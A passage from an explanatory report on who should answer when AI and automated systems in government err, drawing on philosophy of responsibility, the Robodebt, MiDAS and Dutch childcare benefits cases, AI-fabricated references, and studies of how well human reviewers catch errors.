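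The gap is between people's desire to see someone punished and the absence of anyone who deserves it. Danaher accepts that this could leave a strict retributivist untroubled, since no guilty person is escaping. In practice, though, people may find a scapegoat, or lose trust in a legal system that never seems to convict anyone. One proposed remedy would make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work, but points to the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

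Few people want anyone jailed over a builder's licence, but the public would probably react differently if an aviation regulator's AI system approved a defective part and an aircraft crashed. In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. A regulator should be wary of that conclusion, because a gap relieves officials of blame while other people bear the harm.

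### Answering without being to blame

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) argues that technology does not create one, and so rejects both the calls to halt AI because of the gap and the attempts to bridge it. Maximilian Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) and argues that AI produces too many responsible people.

Kiener's argument depends on separating blame from what he calls answerability, the obligation to account for one's conduct to those it harmed. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but we would think very badly of him if he said the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can fairly expect him to explain what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in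 it. In Kiener's view, a person must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Many people meet this condition when an AI system causes harm, including engineers, testers, safety consultants, users and executives. A small contribution may weaken the obligation to answer but does not remove it. A victim cannot question all these people, and picking one would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that somebody can solve this problem by taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. A regulator can arrange this in advance by appointing a system owner, a named official with authority to deploy, change or stop the AI system. An official who accepts that post would have little reason to complain later that the choice was arbitrary.

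Some philosophers will object that answering without being at fault is not real moral responsibility. Kiener replies that it is unclear why anyone would need blame as well once a fair system of answering exists, although he allows for blame where an inquiry finds fault. That allowance is essential for a public agency. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that the actor face possible consequences, and an owner who only ever had to explain would have little to lose by ignoring a bad test result.

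### Many hands, and the nearest pair of hands

Public administration had a version of this problem long before AI. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, first published in 1980, named it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He argued that the two usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everybody collectively, distort the idea of responsibility.

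In his later essay, Thompson tries to assign as much responsibility to individuals as possible. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one official it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. He also recommends describing the failure precisely. After an oil spill, it may be possible to identify who skipped the usual precautions when drilling, even if nobody can say who caused all the damage. For the licensing agency, it is better to ask who approved the system for demolition licences without testing it on any than to ask who caused 400 wrong refusals.

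Even so, the harm can exceed everything that individuals did wrong. Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design, with a duty to look for structural defects and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, others will know whom to blame. These overseers should be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends in it. As an example of what goes wrong otherwise, Thompson cites the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which declined to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

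When investigators and reporters look for an individual to blame, they may settle on the wrong one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame falls on the human operator nearest to an automated system, even one who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

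Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a cooling tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error, although managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

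Operators are sometimes at fault in such cases. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the software had failed to recognise her, the car's own automatic braking was disabled, and the safety driver had not braked in time. Elish complains that attention moved quickly to the driver. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. But operators do not always get the blame. After a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry.

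A licensing official who reviews AI decisions could easily be blamed for errors they had little power to prevent, because their name is on every refusal and a manager looking for someone to blame can find it immediately. If the agency allows 20 minutes for a case that needs two hours, a reviewer who misses an error has done roughly what the agency asked, and the person who set the workload is more answerable for the error than the reviewer.

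### A human chain up to elected officials

Schmitz and Bryson offer the most direct account of who should answer inside a government body. Their framework requires an agency to keep clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI affects. It also requires that the people who use a system be able to verify that it works correctly, and that the agency introduce AI only where it does not damage either of two purposes of the civil service: carrying out legislation faithfully and providing long-term stability.

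They derive the first requirement from how bureaucracy gets its authority. Voters elect representatives, who pass laws and oversee officials, who oversee other officials. A decision is legitimate because anyone can trace responsibility back along this chain. Every moral agent in the chain, meaning everyone who can bear responsibility, must therefore be a human who ultimately answers to elected officials. An AI system cannot be a link, and neither can a vendor, the company that supplies the system or its underlying model. Some official must be responsible for each.

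Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistakenly treat the machine as the responsible party. An agency creates one when it tells a builder that "the system decided" and considers the matter closed. They argue that ethics sinks result from design choices and that agencies can avoid them, but that the people who carry responsibility need real discretion as well as something to lose. Otherwise the agency has built a "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for decisions they had little control over.

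The requirement to verify is harder to meet than they suggest. They argue that officials need not understand a model's inner workings because officials can compare its inputs with its outputs. This works for their example, a system that marks disputed points in two documents, but much less well for the comment summaries that Ascher discussed. The chain is also weaker at some regulators, since legislatures often deliberately keep them at a distance from ministers. At these regulators, the last link may be a committee hearing or an appointment every few years.

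Schmitz and Bryson's framework is theoretical, and they did not test it in a working agency. It also does not specify which human should answer for what.

### Seven candidates and four tests

The arguments so far suggest four tests of who should answer, which are authority to stop the system, information about its faults, time to act, and power to repair the harm. The first two correspond to Matthias's control and knowledge. Time to act matters because of what happened to the operators Elish describes. Power to repair the harm matters because an applicant usually wants a correct decision more than someone to blame. The table applies the tests to the invented licensing agency, assuming that it buys its model from a vendor and reports to a minister.

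| Candidate | Authority to stop the system | Information about its faults | Time to act | Power to repair the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing official | Can block one decision | Sees single cases, rarely a pattern | About 20 minutes a case | Can correct a case before it takes effect |
| Line supervisor | Perhaps for one team | Sees the team's corrections and complaints | Days | Can have the team's cases reopened |
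| System owner | Yes | Test results, logs and complaints, if the agency collects them | Days or weeks | Can order a search for affected cases |
| Agency head | Yes | Whatever staff report | Weeks, among many other duties | Can pay for corrections and apologise |
| Minister | Indirectly, through directions, budgets or new law | Little, and late | Months | Can change the law or find money |
| Vendor | Can withdraw or alter the model | Knows the model well and the licensing cases badly | Depends on the contract | Can repair the model but cannot grant a licence |
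| Agency as a body | Yes, through its officers | Nearly all of it, but scattered among staff | Yes, if somebody acts | Can redecide cases, pay and reform |

Among individuals, the system owner is the best choice to answer for errors, but only if the owner can see the error figures and suspend the system without needing three signatures. Otherwise, the owner would take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. If the owner asks to suspend the system and the agency head refuses, the head should answer for errors after that date. The line supervisor is easy to overlook but may be the first person to notice that several reviewers keep correcting the same mistake. The supervisor should be required to report this and should answer for failing to do so.

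A minister can rarely know about a fault in a licensing model, so blaming the minister for it would usually be unfair. But the minister can fairly be asked to answer in parliament for approving the budget that cut the number of officials from 50 to ten.

### Individuals, agencies and vendors

The best reason to name individuals is that people behave differently when they expect to be questioned personally. A legislative committee that asks an agency why it ignored a warning may get a carefully drafted letter, but a named owner has to say when they read the warning and what they did next. Naming individuals also has drawbacks. Good candidates may refuse the post, a nervous owner may hide problems, and a new owner may face questions about a predecessor's choice.

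An agency can still answer for a decision after the staff involved have left. As Thompson notes, defenders of collective responsibility also argue that the organisation is best able to compensate victims and make reforms. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson thinks this matters little in practice, since a court can fine an organisation either way. He objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because that treats careful and careless members alike. A further weakness of fining a regulator is that taxpayers may end up paying.

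The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is, which he calls a problem of no hands. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. In any case, an agency should be slow to declare that none of its members is responsible, because everyone who works there benefits from that conclusion.

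There is a strong case for holding vendors accountable too. A vendor may be the only party able to repair the underlying model, and it may learn of a fault from one customer months before another customer finds it. Leaving vendors out would give them less reason to look for faults or report them. But a vendor did not decide to use its model on demolition licences, and voters cannot remove it. The vendor should therefore answer to the agency, under a contract that requires it to disclose faults and changes, and the agency should answer to the applicant. A builder who is refused a licence by mistake should not have to work out whether the model or the agency's instructions caused the error before anyone will correct it.

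Explaining and repairing can therefore begin before anyone knows who was to blame. Suppose the licensing system has misread an insurance rule and wrongly refused 400 builders. The agency owes each of them an explanation and a new decision straight away. The system owner has to explain to the agency head how the system passed its tests, the vendor has to tell the owner what changed in the model, and the reviewers have to describe what they checked. Who deserves blame depends on what these answers reveal. If the owner saw the error figures in March and did nothing until September, the owner does. If the agency head refused to pay for tests, or the vendor changed the model without the notice its contract required, whoever did so deserves most of the blame. If everyone took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame, but the 400 builders should still get their licences.

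## Who has answered for past failures?

Matthias's responsibility gap arises only when nobody knew what a machine would do. The largest failures of automated government so far mostly involved simple rules, and in Australia and the Netherlands people inside the agencies had warned of problems. The people harmed still waited years for compensation, and few officials faced a penalty. Two more recent failures, both involving AI-generated text, had consequences within months.

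### Robodebt and the warnings about it

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the department raised a debt unless the person could disprove the figure, sometimes with pay records from years earlier. Before Robodebt, staff helped by obtaining pay slips or bank statements themselves, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024).

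Suppose a cleaner earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging those earnings over the whole year assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, so the system would count A$13,000 as undeclared income. The rule was fixed and involved no machine learning, and anyone who understood it could have predicted this error.

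Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). One of them, former nurse Felicity de Somerville, had just finished maternity leave when the government took A$11,500 from her bank account, and she could not afford medical care for her daughter. Two mothers whose sons took their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices took part in the court case.

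In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, quotes this account from the royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. He adds that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme was running. In his view, the lack of a legal basis "certainly became clear by 2017", more than two years before the scheme ended.

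Officials could also see that the system would produce nearly ten times as many cases as staff could investigate. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that the department expected the system to trigger 867,000 interventions over three years, but had enough staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year.

### Penalties for Robodebt officials

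After the royal commission, independent reviewers examined whether 16 current and former public servants had broken the public service's code of conduct. They found that 12 had broken it a total of 97 times. The Australian Public Service Commission named only two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services.

The reviewers found that in 2017 Campbell failed to make sure the department sought legal advice on the scheme, and did not respond adequately to public criticism and whistleblowers. She also restarted averaging that August, when she knew or ought to have known that the resulting debts might be wrong. The reviewers did not uphold an allegation that she misled Cabinet. Leon told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". She was later slow to seek the Solicitor-General's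 advice on the scheme and to act on it.

Neither former agency head could receive a penalty, because both had left the public service. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former agency heads. Only four of the 12 officials were still public servants, and the penalties for current staff ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. One official retired before a penalty could take effect. The reviewers thought some of those who had left might well have faced dismissal if they had stayed. For five years, those who left must disclose the findings if asked when they apply for public service work.

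These inquiries clearly show Thompson's problem of many hands. Senior officials repeatedly blamed their peers, superiors and junior staff, and many said they had been too busy to give the risks enough attention. The taskforce that supported the reviewers replied that "delegating functions is not the same as delegating accountability", but also accepted that no one was solely accountable for the scheme.

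### The corruption inquiry

In July 2023 the royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). They were five senior officials and Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who had been minister for social services when the scheme began. In June 2024 the NACC announced that it would not investigate, because doing so would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, 2025). Hundreds of people complained. The NACC's inspector then found the decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). The NACC began investigating in April 2025 (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026).

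In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had deliberately told officials at the Department of Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a reply. The Commission cleared Morrison because he was entitled to rely on his departments' advice.

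Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted on these findings. The most damaging evidence was what they told investigators, which prosecutors cannot use in a criminal trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens explains that anti-corruption bodies can override legal protections such as the right not to incriminate oneself, but that the law in return limits how prosecutors can use the answers.

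De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

### Compensation for Robodebt

The government promised to cancel the unlawful debts and refund the A$751 million. In 2021 it also settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs. Roughly 394,000 people shared what was left after those costs, an average of less than A$300 each.

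The judge who approved that settlement thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have acted unlawfully while knowing of, or being recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the harm. The claimants accused the holders of five senior posts of this.

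The government settled that claim before trial, agreeing to pay up to A$548.5 million more without admitting liability. The court approved the settlement in June 2026. It includes A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The officials pay nothing because the claimants sued the government as the officials' employer.

About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each of them after the company that financed the case takes its A$35 million. The company had been expected to ask for A$71.25 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Most people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment,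 which might pay much more. Some of the debts will be 13 years old by mid-2028, when the law firm handling the claims expects to start paying individual assessments, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That almost exactly equals the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money the government was never owed.

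### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases. A federal appeals court described how it worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2019). The system looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, the system treated the claim as fraudulent. Like Robodebt, it followed fixed rules and spread workers' pay evenly over time, though across a quarter rather than a year.

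Michigan acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings its unemployment system made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still reviewing others. Some of the claims dated back to 2007, because the system also searched six years of old records. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes how the agency wrongly seized people's wages and tax refunds.

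One of the two main routes claimants used to seek damages was suing the agency in state court, as they did in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The case reached the Michigan Supreme Court more than once, and in July 2022 the court held that people could claim money from the state for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. The $20 million settlement that followed depended on the legislature providing the money, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022), so taxpayers paid for it.

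A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024), more than eight years after the automated findings had ended. One of the class's lawyers told Bridge Michigan that its members recovered more than 100% of their losses (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the class had only about 3,000 members, whereas the agency had initially estimated that the system affected more than 40,000 people. One reason for the difference is that Michigan gives people very little time to notify the state that they intend to sue. An earlier settlement allowed many people outside the class to get their fraud findings reversed and sometimes to get refunds.

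In *Cahoo*, claimants sued agency officials and vendors in federal court. US officials can usually rely on qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the appeals court refused to dismiss the due-process claim against the officials on this ground, because the right to notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property was clearly established. The case ended without any court holding an official or a vendor liable, although the 2019 ruling had looked like an important precedent for holding individuals liable for an automated system.

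Claims like those in *Cahoo* are difficult because each claimant has to connect their loss to what a particular official or company did. An official may have approved the system without knowing how it treated unanswered questionnaires, and a vendor can say it built what the agency ordered. The *Bauserman* claimants could sue the agency under Michigan's constitution without first working out which official or company caused their loss.

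### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

After the 2021 judgment on Robodebt, Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, complained that no minister had been punished, whereas the Dutch government had resigned over a similar scandal. Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch scandal involved a system that learned from data. From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a model trained on past applications to give claims a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using citizenship in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

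The model helped choose whom to investigate, but much of the harm came from how strictly officials then interpreted the law. Parents who could not prove a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. A fairer model would have changed who was investigated, but parents would still have faced ruinous debts over small mistakes.

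The National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of parents in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer who worked there, told managers in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the families. The managers didn't follow her advice.

The political consequences were greater in the Netherlands than in Australia or Michigan. A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet's resignation had limited effect, because an election was already due two months later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation, partly because the state itself is immune from prosecution under Dutch law.

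The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and tens of thousands of parents have qualified. This was far more than the average Robodebt settlement payment, although many of the Dutch families had lost more. The Data Protection Authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million, but the fine only moved public money from one part of the state to another.

### Invented references and an invented match

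In April 2026 South Africa's government suspended officials over invented references in two policy documents. The news site News24, which exposed the problem, found that 102 of the 148 references in one document were false. The other document was a draft national AI policy. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal the same month, and a formal notice followed in June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

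It is unclear how the disciplinary cases ended. The Department of Home Affairs, one of the two departments involved, announced four dismissals and five written warnings in November 2026 (SAnews, *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct*, 2026). But the department described these as part of a crackdown on corruption and misconduct and did not mention AI or false references, so they may be unrelated to the suspensions.

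Both the people who drafted the documents and the people who approved them should have to answer for the references. Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to find. At five minutes each, one person could have checked all 148 in about two working days. Governments keep making this mistake. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI fabrications embarrassed them.

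In England, an AI error contributed to the departure of a police chief. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa, and a local safety group barred them. The force's evidence cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of parliament that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the reference to the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

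The AI error was only part of the failure, because the police inspectorate also found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. A force that does this is less likely to check a convenient fact. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that she had lost confidence in Guildford, but only the local police and crime commissioner could dismiss him. Guildford retired two days later.

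### Did the penalties reach people who could have stopped the system?

| Case | Kind of system | People harmed | Consequences for individuals | Who paid compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | About 433,000 | Penalties for serving officials; two corruption findings; no prosecutions | Australian government |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | More than 20,000 confirmed | No court held an official liable | State of Michigan |
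| Dutch childcare benefits | Model trained on past cases, with strict recovery rules | Tens of thousands of parents | Cabinet resigned; no prosecutions | Dutch government |
| South African documents | Generative AI | Nobody directly | Suspensions, with unclear outcomes | Nobody |
| West Midlands Police | Generative AI | Supporters kept out of one match | Chief constable retired | Nobody |

Campbell and Leon each had the authority to stop Robodebt and enough information to see that they should at least investigate it. They received the most public criticism, but the reprimands, fines and demotions went to people who were still employed. This gives officials a reason to leave when an inquiry is coming. Guildford's retirement also meant nobody had to decide whether to dismiss him. A regulator could reduce the problem by investigating quickly, while the system owner and the managers above them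 are still in their posts.

Ministers had more authority than any official, but they could more easily say that nobody had told them. This defence worked for Morrison, and it may have been fair to him, since officials had removed the warning from the Cabinet proposal. Monash Lens objects that it lets ministers escape responsibility for their policy choices if they are careful about what they ask. The Australian Public Service Commission took a stricter view of public servants, saying that "'but I wasn't told' does not cut it". If the same standard applied to ministers, Morrison would have had to explain why he did not ask what had happened to the legislation that officials had said was necessary.

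Officials were more likely to get into serious trouble for concealing a problem than for creating it. Withnell and Wilson misled colleagues or the Ombudsman, the findings against Leon included misrepresenting the legal position, and Guildford had given parliament a false account. A misleading statement usually has one author and a date, so it is much easier to prove than an official's part in designing a bad system. The danger is that an official who never asks questions will have nothing to conceal. The findings against Campbell are therefore useful, because most concern her failure to find things out.

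Front-line staff did not become a moral crumple zone in the Robodebt inquiries, even though some of their superiors tried to blame them. The Australian Public Service Commission acknowledged that junior officers had raised concerns and their superiors had not listened. The South African suspensions may turn out differently if the people who drafted the documents lose their jobs and the people who approved the documents do not.

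### Where the money came from

In all three of the older cases, the compensation came from public money, which puts little pressure on the individuals responsible. It may not put much pressure on the agency either if the money comes from the legislature rather than from the agency's own budget, as it did in Michigan.

If officials had to pay damages personally, they might approve every doubtful application rather than risk losing their house over a wrongly refused licence. Immunity from damages is therefore easier to defend when officials can still face discipline. Michigan's officials did not have to pay anything, and the best-known internal consequence was that the state moved the agency's director to another post in 2017.

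Vendors have almost entirely escaped accountability. In Australia and the Netherlands, the main faults lay in the government's own rules, so there was no obvious company to sue. Michigan used vendors, but no court held them liable. A vendor is more likely to repay the agency that hired it than to compensate members of the public harmed by its errors, because they usually have no contract with it. In 2025, for example, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee to the Australian government department that had hired it, after its report was found to contain invented references.

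Compensation also depended on someone being willing to finance a case. The judge in 2021 thought it unlikely that the Robodebt claimants could have sued unless their lawyers had agreed to be paid only if they won. Most of the debts were too small to justify hiring a lawyer, but together they were worth a class action. The 400 builders in the invented licensing agency would have a harder time if each had lost a different amount of work and had to prove it separately.

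### What the penalties changed

Robodebt and MiDAS stopped issuing automated findings years before the main settlements or any penalties. Robodebt ended in November 2019, and the disciplinary findings came in September 2024. MiDAS stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, according to the dates in the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). The penalties therefore came too late to protect people from those systems, although they might discourage officials from building similar ones.

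There is little evidence that holding people to account for past failures has changed behaviour. Australia's public service commissioner says public servants act differently because of the royal commission and because they know they have to answer for their work, but he offers no measurements. Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* notes that the government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. But a critic told SBS after the corruption findings that the government had still not introduced a promised six-year limit on recovering old debts.

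Michigan's agency announced that it would replace MiDAS, which had cost $47 million, with a new system for $78 million, nearly four times the settlement. The agency will still need to detect fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that a later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes. An agency that responds to false accusations by checking less may make more improper payments.

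The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that if the department had obtained competent independent legal advice before going to Cabinet, Robodebt would very likely not have gone ahead without new legislation, if at all. Such advice would have cost a tiny fraction of the A$548.5 million settlement. It would also have required a named person to say in writing whether income averaging was lawful, and officials would have found that opinion harder to ignore than a warning from another department.

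Agencies also depend on staff who are willing to report faults. In July 2026 a Services Australia employee alleged that the agency had mistreated her because she took part in the royal commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). If the allegation is true, her colleagues have good reason not to report faults in future systems.

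## Does a human check on each decision prevent mistakes?

Having an official check each automated decision before it takes effect works only if the official can tell a wrong decision from a right one and is willing to say so. This kind of review is the usual answer to failures like Michigan's, where most of the automated fraud findings were wrong. The official might catch the machine's errors and, having considered the case, could explain the result to the person affected. Agencies' usual reliance on this answer is partly because it seems to solve the accountability problem without much change to the rest of the agency.

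### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to read the case, access to the original documents as well as the AI system's account of them, enough skill to decide the case themselves, and the freedom to disagree with the system. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues in the FedScoop article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that an agency can satisfy a formal requirement for human review with a reviewer who lacks the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system.

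Reviewers are always free to disagree on paper, so it is easy to overlook whether they are free to do so in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers may hesitate to override a system in case its recommendation turns out to have been right. A licensing official who approves a builder against the system's advice must explain the decision if the builder's wall falls down, while an official who agrees with a bad refusal can say that the system recommended it. The instructions for HUD's deregulation tool made this imbalance worse by requiring staff to give reasons only when they disagreed.

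The EDPS gives the example of Durham police in England, who in 2017 began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that agencies treat a system as if it were deciding on its own when reviewers rely on it this heavily.

### Earlier research

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human review. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask, so the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to justify using faulty systems. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to publish evidence that its planned form of review works.

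A common explanation for weak review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The evidence for it is mixed. In three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with civil servants, participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction any more than the same prediction from a human expert. But one of the experiments with citizens found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform badly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefits affair had recently made them more alert to discrimination.

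Dutch police officers also used AI advice selectively in *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment with a mock crime-prediction system. They followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these might well reject a recommendation that seemed odd to them. But if an AI system's mistakes about foreign qualifications match a reviewer's own mistaken belief, the reviewer will approve them without realising they are wrong.

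### When the advice is wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong advice affects people who know the field. In the study, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food benefits each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. A control group of 31 worked without help and got 49% right, while guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had chosen these suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's overall accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

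Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 76%, 27 points above the control group. But on questions where the chatbot could be wrong, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion scored 18 points below the control group's 38%. The effect was worst on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The control group got at least three-quarters of those questions right, so many caseworkers probably knew enough to reject the wrong suggestion but accepted it anyway.

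Caseworkers also had very little idea how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their impression of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and this figure did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. As a result, they rejected good advice as well as accepting bad advice. Those whose chatbot was always right still got 35% of the hard questions wrong. Years of experience made little difference.

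The problem may be smaller for regulators than the experiment suggests. Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and the typical answer took less than 40 seconds. An official with the rule book and the case file open should catch more errors. But 37% of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, and officials with a long queue of cases may be no more attentive.

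Discrimination is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because it may be visible only across many cases. A reviewer who sees one refusal at a time cannot know that the system refuses women twice as often as men. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair, and participants were equally likely to follow either. In interviews, many put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the EU Policy Lab concluded that they needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Such guidance would help only when the discrimination is obvious in a single case.

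### Where people and AI did better together

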